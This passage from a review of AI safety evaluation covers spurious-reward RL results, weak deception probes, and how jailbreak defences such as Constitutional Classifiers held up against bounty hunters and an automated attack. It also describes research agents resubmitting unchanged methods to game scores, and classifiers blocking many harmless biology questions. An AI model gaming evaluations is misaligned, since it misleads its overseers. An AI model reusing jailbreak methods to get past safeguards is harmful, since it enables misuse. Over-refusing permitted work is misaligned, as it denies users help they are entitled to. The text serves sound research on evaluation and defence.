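Finally, researchers should retune both the method and the baseline on each model and report how much tuning each one needed. If the method fails on a new model with its old settings, the settings may be at fault, since the best DPO settings for one model size can be the worst for another. If retuning fixes the problem, the method transfers but its settings don't, and anyone who adopts it will have to do the same tuning.

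### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

The best-known recent transfer failure is in mathematics rather than safety. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a question several times, and a program rewards each answer with 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with progressively worse ones and changed nothing else. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark before this training.

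| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a coin toss for each answer) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A paper that tested only on this model could have reported a gain of over 20 points from a new reward that carried no information.

The researchers repeated the experiment on eight models besides the two Qwen2.5-Math models. Models of the same family mostly behaved alike. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved even when rewarded for wrong answers, but the Llama and OLMo models nearly always stayed flat or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. Similarly, two published methods that train with very little supervision produced strong results on Qwen models but often didn't improve others.

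*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a later survey, describes a related difference between model families. In an experiment it cites, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

### Why random rewards helped

Shao and colleagues found that training had amplified the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers included Python code, although the model had no way to run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Simply making the model start its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points to 64.4%, compared with a gain of 21 points from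 random rewards. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

It is less clear how random rewards could amplify anything. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards should push every answer up and down equally. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping never stops its rise. On average, random rewards therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

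Other experiments on clipping have produced conflicting results. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower performance considerably with GRPO but left it flat with two other algorithms, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in those runs.

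Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced steady gains. These results are good evidence of contamination, but the new test also differed in other ways. Its answers were long decimals, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses.

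Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside the models. As training with wrong rewards continued, MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the full text became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Qwen3-8B, a later model, showed a similar pattern to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as one would expect if models in the same family share contaminated data.

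Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the same model with better prompting, which requires no training. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model scored much higher without its official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to that level.

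### Results that complicate the family pattern

Contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. Yan's team had found no memorisation in this model family. Random rewards added an average of 4.3 points at the end of general pretraining, and 26.8 points after a little more training on a curated mixture of data. Four of the eight runs from that later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 78%.

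The effect wasn't stable even then. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A researcher who did one run from one checkpoint could have concluded either that random rewards work on OLMo or that they don't.

The kind of training a model has already had matters too. Random rewards usually make ordinary Llama models worse, but Chen and colleagues found that they improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the version trained on a reasoning model's answers. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. Runs with clipping also improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers. This explanation probably isn't sufficient either, because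 when Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, the later checkpoint still gained more.

The mechanism therefore remains unsettled. Several groups have reproduced the original finding that random rewards can raise scores, but it was too simple to say that this works on Qwen and not on other model families.

### What this teaches about testing training methods

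Correct rewards were still useful in these experiments. They also improved the OLMo models, and they had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. On that test, the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The experiments don't show that safety training has the same problem.

*Spurious Rewards* shows that an improved score is weak evidence that the training signal caused the improvement. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points, so a paper could credit only that part of the gain to knowing the answers. The conference version recommends random or wrong rewards as a routine control. A paper on training a model to be honest could include the same control. If random rewards reduce lying nearly as much as the honesty reward does, the training has probably brought out a tendency the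 model already had.

The control has to run on every model family, because the gain from random rewards on Qwen is a poor predictor of the gain on Llama. It also needs several seeds.

### Steering vectors

The simple steering method that outperformed SAEs in *AxBench* adds a steering vector, which is an average difference in activity usually calculated from pairs of texts. A vector from one model generally can't be used in another, whose internal activity may not even have the same number of dimensions. To test whether the method transfers, researchers therefore have to calculate new vectors for each model.

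Transfer can fail even within one model. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that a vector's effect varied substantially from input to input, partly because of accidental biases for some concepts. Many vectors still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, but for several concepts reasonable changes made them fail. An average can hide this variation. If a vector makes honest answers 20 percentage points more likely on 60% of inputs and 10 points less likely on the other 40%, its average effect is still an 8-point improvement.

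Later work offers a partial way to predict failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built from seven variations of the prompt. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in a similar direction to their average, measured by mean cosine similarity. For 100 differences of equal length that are all perpendicular to one another, this similarity is only 0.1, and the average represents none of them well. Steering also worked better when the activity for the two kinds of text was clearly separated into clusters. Researchers can calculate both quantities with little compute before steering the model, but the quantities only correlate with reliability, so they can't guarantee that a particular vector will work.

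### Deception probes and new kinds of lie

A probe that detects deception has to work on lies unlike those in its training data, because nobody can collect examples of every lie a model might tell. Many transfer tests are easier than this. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about geography that perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. Only the topic changed, so the probe may have learned to recognise the role-play, as the paper acknowledges.

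*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a harder test on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes had an AUC above 0.95 on the type of lie they were trained on. Probes trained on one of five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on another type, expectation-inverted lying, had an AUC of about 0.28 on those five types. Guessing would give 0.5, so this probe usually scored true statements as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its output would give 0.72, but an auditor facing an unfamiliar kind of lie wouldn't know to do that.

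A smaller Llama model showed a similar pattern, so using a larger one didn't solve the problem. But probes transferred between factual lies and sycophancy substantially better in base models than in chat models. A good result on a base model is therefore weak support for using the method on the chatbot made from it. The failures don't prove that models lack a general representation of lying, since a probe trained on more varied examples might find one.

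*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes similar results from an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, on which detectors often failed to transfer between types of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie. It also cites work in which linear probes failed when statements changed from affirmative to negated.

Training data seems to account for much of this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on personas that contradict the facts. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data. Some developers called their probes deception detectors but trained them on data for detecting lies. The difference matters in role-play, because a model playing a flat-earther says false things without trying to deceive anyone.

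A narrower probe may work better than a universal one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that the wording of the system prompt explains 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by up to 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knows in advance which type to look for can achieve much of the gain.

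### When one model is enough

Developers can reasonably argue that a method is useful even if it works on only one important model. A safeguard that works only on a chatbot used by millions of people is still worth having, and the chatbot's developer has little reason to care whether it works on a competitor's.

This is a good reason not to require every paper to show transfer between model families. Papers should still test new tasks, because users won't restrict themselves to the benchmark. A gain on one family also doesn't establish why the method works. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, for example, but it would have been wrong to infer that they had taught the model mathematics.

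A claim should be no broader than its evidence. "Random rewards improve mathematical reasoning" is much too broad. A defensible version is "With GRPO and the default system prompt, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Most Llama and OLMo models we tested did not improve." A claim about a deception probe should name the model and version, the prompts, the kinds of lie the probe detected and the kinds it missed. Claims should also name the exact checkpoint, since a small amount of further training changed the OLMo results.

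## Whether gains last a year, and who checks

A transfer test uses models that already exist when a paper appears. To learn whether a gain lasts, someone has to retest the technique later with attacks and models developed since then. A year is usually long enough for both to change.

### How to revisit a technique

The first step in checking whether a gain has lasted is to restate the original claim no more broadly than the evidence supported, including the model, the attacks or tasks, the result and the baseline. Later descriptions of a method often drop these details, and nobody can re-test a claim about "jailbreaks" without knowing which ones the original paper tested.

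The next step is to repeat the original test, and then try the strongest attacks published since. If the original result doesn't reproduce, there is no gain to test against newer attacks. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update closed models without announcing it, so the original system may be gone. In that case, outputs saved from the original test may be the only evidence left.

The third step is to measure how much the technique improves a current model. Suppose a defence lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 20% when it was new. A year later, attacks succeed 15% of the time on a newer model without the defence and 12% of the time with it. The defence now lowers the rate by 3 percentage points instead of 40, but reporting only the 12% would make it look more effective than when it was new.

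Independent reproductions help show whether a technique is a real advance. Its use in practice is also evidence, but weak evidence, since a company may keep a useless filter out of caution. Still, a company that pays to run a safeguard and puts up with complaints about refusals has some reason to check that it works.

A gain that seems to have vanished may have met one of four fates:

| What happened | What a re-test finds | Example |
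|---|---|---|
| The gain was never real | It disappears in the original setting once the comparison is fair | Most claimed gains in metric learning, after equal tuning |
| Better models overtook it | It reproduces on the old model, but a current model does as well without the technique | Defences against a static prompt injection that never worked on GPT-5 Mini anyway |
| New attacks defeated it | It reproduces only against the old attacks | MetaSecAlign, where attack success rose from 2% to 96% |
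| It became standard practice | Removing the technique makes a current system worse | The KL penalty in RLHF |

An outsider who adds a technique to a newer model may measure no gain, either because the model does well without it or because the developer has already built it in. Telling these apart requires training the model without the technique, which usually only the developer can do.

Citation counts don't show whether a gain has lasted, because researchers cite a defence when they break it or need a weak baseline, and they stop citing methods that have become routine. An automatic tally at Waseda University lists 2,806 preprints on attacks and defences from slightly less than a year, up to September 2026, but paper counts measure activity rather than progress.

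### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually full record. They are separate models that monitor what a user sends and what the chatbot writes, and block anything that looks dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They had a language model generate examples of each subject, varied the examples by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results.

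Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks. They reasoned that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with many steps, so an occasional successful jailbreak would be of little use.

The evidence came from two different systems. People attacked an early prototype for more than 3,000 hours, with prizes of up to $15,000, and none of them got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the paper reports no human attacks on it. A careless reader could credit one system with both the prototype's resistance to people and the later version's modest increases in refusals and computation.

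In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system built to block questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days, and then four participants got past all eight questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) counts one of their jailbreaks as universal and another as borderline. The 339 participants who passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Unlike real attackers, they had an automated grader that showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic didn't change all week. Even so, the claim of "no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours" no longer held for the approach, and it was fairer to say that a motivated crowd took several days to find one.

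### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the old design further and found that attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question, so they built a classifier that reads the two together. To save compute, the final version first screens every conversation with a linear probe on the chatbot's internal activity and passes only the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier.

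The table gives their results for four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in ordinary use | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
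| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable per query as the old design, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 1 would occur about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence of improvement. However, the guarded models, questions and prizes also changed.

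The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the old design in the table refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The 0.38% was also estimated from 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish it from no increase.

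Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside it found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A system may therefore have a universal jailbreak even if nobody in a prize programme finds one.

### Outside attacks and the latest evidence

The strongest published outside test is *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The paper introduced an automated attack that needs no access to a system's internals. It reports that the attack raised the average score on dangerous biology questions from 0% to 25.5% against Constitutional Classifiers, and to 68% with some extra prompting. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Anthropic confirmed that it would have counted as a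 universal jailbreak.

AISI describes its target as the defence that had survived 3,700 hours of human attacks, so the result may not apply to the second generation. The $330 cost excludes months of development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. Someone who sends hundreds of thousands of queries and keeps triggering a classifier is also easy to notice, so AISI recommends looking for patterns across many queries. OpenAI's GPT-5 input classifier also failed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have added countermeasures.

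In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with exceptional hacking skills, with stricter classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic doesn't call these Constitutional Classifiers in its announcements, so how well they work is better evidence about the general approach than about the 2025 method. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for the model.

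People also disagreed about what counted as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected a hacker's claim to have broken the model within days of its release. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. Without a shared scale like this, a developer and an outside tester can reach opposite conclusions about the same output.

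False alarms became much more common on this model. Anthropic had expected this, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. A small test published by seconds0, with no named author, found that the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology. That rate can't be compared with the earlier 0.05%, because few users ask mainly exam questions about biology and medicine. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August.

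A developer can make the same kind of safeguard much stricter or looser within months, so a low attack success rate and a low refusal rate can be considered together only if both were measured on the same version at the same setting.

In October, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described another layer, in which Claude rates each conversation's safety after replying. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged on Fable 5, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Some of that misuse may involve subjects the classifiers don't cover, but tests in which people try to extract eight or ten answers could not have revealed it.

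After almost two years, the original gain looks real, although a new attack has partly defeated it. Anthropic now uses this kind of filtering as standard practice. The weak point is independent reproduction. The attacks by AISI and others on Anthropic's own systems are valuable, but reproducing the result would mean rebuilding the classifiers and repeating the comparison that gave 86% and 4.4%.

It is also unclear which part of the technique is responsible for the gains. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attacks, Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe almost matched a fine-tuned language model while using a tiny fraction of the compute. The probe learned from the same synthetic examples, so the data may matter more than the kind of classifier.

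### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tried something similar in 2022 and was disappointed. A language model continued short stories, and a small classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The researchers wanted a filter that practically never failed, because the task was a stand-in for preventing catastrophes. They paid people to find injuries that the classifier missed, then trained it on those examples.

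On random samples, filtering lowered the share of continuations with injuries from 2.4% to 0.002%. The adversarial training had a much smaller effect. It raised the time people needed to find a failure, using a tool that suggested word substitutions, from 13 minutes to 26.

In a public discussion soon after publication, a critic asked whether the project had worked, since doubling the time an attack takes is far from making attacks infeasible. Ten doublings would turn 13 minutes into about nine days, but the critic suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. A researcher on the project replied that they had made real progress but had hoped for more, and had probably improved attacks more than defences. By a rough estimate, the word-substitution tool made attacks ten times faster, while the training only doubled the time they took.

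Later that year the team reported in a longer reassessment that the adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random samples and that the classifier still missed some blatant injuries. They also said, in a note added to their original announcement, that its tone had been too positive for such weak results. Poor choices in their own training process might explain the outcome, so they did not conclude that adversarial training can't work.

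This case shows why the first step is to restate the claim. No better model or new attack has overturned the claim that adversarial training doubled the time needed for an attack. The project fell short of a different claim, that the method could make a filter reliable enough for high-stakes use.

In the discussion, the researcher suggested that a bigger model, more attack data and a more precisely defined task would help. Constitutional Classifiers had all three and did much better. This only weakly supports the suggestion, because the projects differ in so many other ways, but it is a reason not to treat a disappointing first attempt as a refutation.

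### Who checks, and what they gain from it

Redwood's researchers checked their own work. In a July 2026 pilot, Navaie looked for checks by others in ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attack study of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0 to 27.8%, and only one person coded the papers. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations.

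The measure is also stricter than it looks, because a new paper can't cite tests that nobody has had time to run. Others tested the circuit breakers paper within two months, but its first version couldn't include those tests. The pilot therefore shows that readers of these papers had no outside evidence at publication, but not how many of the claims someone checked later.

A few people do much of the later checking. Nicholas Carlini, for example, co-wrote the re-tests of image defences in 2018 and 2020 and of language-model defences in 2025. Carlini, one of the field's best-known critics, now works at Anthropic, so he is no longer independent of every developer. Companies also pay outsiders to attack their systems, but the companies choose the questions and decide what counts as success. Government institutes are more independent, though they often rely on developers for access.

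Researchers gain more from developing a new method than from carefully replicating an old one. Navaie lists weak rewards for negative results and for adversarial critique among the gaps in current practice. Breaking a well-known defence is an exception because journals and conferences will publish the result, but a researcher who spends a month failing to break one has much less to submit.

This probably makes original papers too favourable to their methods and follow-up papers over-represent the methods that failed. Prizes have a similar effect. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who got past its demo, but the many hours of failed attempts were also evidence. Anthropic published those hours, which partly corrects for this. A funder could go further by setting aside part of each grant for another team to try to repeat the main result a year later, and paying that team the same whatever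 it finds.

LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work, holds a yearly review in which users reassess and vote on older posts. By then, readers know whether anyone has built on an idea. Most reviewers judge from memory and later discussion. This takes less work than rerunning experiments, but it means the vote is better evidence of an idea's influence than of how well it works.

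Others have proposed codes and checklists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* was an early attempt at shared standards, with public source files so that others could improve the advice. Navaie's proposed code has eight principles, a scoring rubric and several levels of disclosure for results that are dangerous or commercially sensitive. It is meant to make claims easier to audit, but a good score would not certify that a system is safe. Navaie recognises that a laboratory may fall behind its competitors if it alone adopts the code, so conferences and funders would have to act together.

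Authors who run a test because a checklist requires it can still run it badly, as Tramèr and his colleagues showed in 2020 when they broke thirteen image defences.

### Is research on robustness making progress?

In February 2025, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that work on language models was repeating a decade of mistakes made with image classifiers. They blame that decade's lack of progress largely on researchers who pursued better benchmark scores without rigorous tests.

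Part of their argument concerns what anyone can measure. The worst behaviour an attacker could cause lies somewhere between two bounds:

worst case found by attacks ≤ true worst case ≤ worst case that a proof allows.

For small image classifiers, researchers could sometimes bring the two bounds fairly close together. For language models, the gap is very large because proofs don't scale and automated attacks are weaker than human attackers. With images, researchers can also find bugs in an attack by removing its limits, but this doesn't work for language models because automated attacks on them can fail even without limits.

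Schwinn and colleagues recommend studying one type of harm at a time, on open models that everyone can test, with shared leaderboards. They also promised to revisit their arguments after a year or more.

A second group, Rando, Zhang and colleagues, independently reached a similar diagnosis. Their *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* gave a short version of the argument in 2025. The 2026 version has a much blunter title, in which the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", but the text changed less. The 2025 abstract cautions that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress", and the 2026 abstract that it "may be failing" to do so. Both versions mainly argue that progress has become hard to define and measure, which is a weaker claim than the 2026 title makes.

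One reply is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true, but they think a field that can't solve narrow, well-defined problems has little hope of solving vague ones. Another reply is that several imperfect layers of defense may be enough in practice. Rando and colleagues agree that layers protect users, but object that outsiders have trouble testing complicated, secret systems.

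There is also some evidence of progress. AISI has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, but reports that certain safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, 2025) found that attackers currently gain more from extra computing than defenders gain from adversarial training, but the trend across model sizes suggested defenders might have the advantage in the long run.

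Much of this dispute is about what counts as progress. The pessimists are right so far if progress means that no attacker can succeed, and Nasr and colleagues' results support them. Constitutional Classifiers are good evidence that defenses can make attacks take more effort, at least for a few narrow subjects guarded by a company that can watch its traffic. The record is much weaker for models that anyone can download. To settle the matter, researchers would need to keep some systems and attack budgets fixed for several years, as they did for images with the 8/255 limit on pixel changes.

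### When AI systems do the research

AI agents can already write attacks and train models with little supervision, so re-testing could take much less human work. But using them could also make re-testing less trustworthy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that AI-run alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone.

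The argument starts from tasks that have no clear measure of success and people judge badly, such as deciding whether a model's honesty in a test is evidence of its honesty in use. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Some of these will be unlike human mistakes. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Agents may also produce more research than people can read, or arguments that people can't follow.

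Combining results can also mislead, even when each result is reasonable. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If the errors come from one shared flaw, all three will be wrong 10% of the time. Agents built on the same model share weights and training data, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

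People make mistakes too, and scientists in most fields correct them through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers can't always rely on this, because the experiment that exposes an error might be the release of a dangerous model. Their argument is convincing for a claim that a very capable model has no hidden goals. It matters less for a jailbreak filter, which people can attack before release and repair afterwards.

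In the study of ten alignment failures, some automated research agents resubmitted unchanged methods, hoping for a lucky score. A held-out test could remove the benefit of doing this, but someone had to decide that the test measured the right thing, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about that kind of judgment.

A reproduction by an AI agent isn't independent merely because a different team ran it. If a model helped develop a technique, the team repeating the work should use a model from another developer and write its own tests. Even that may not be enough, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text.
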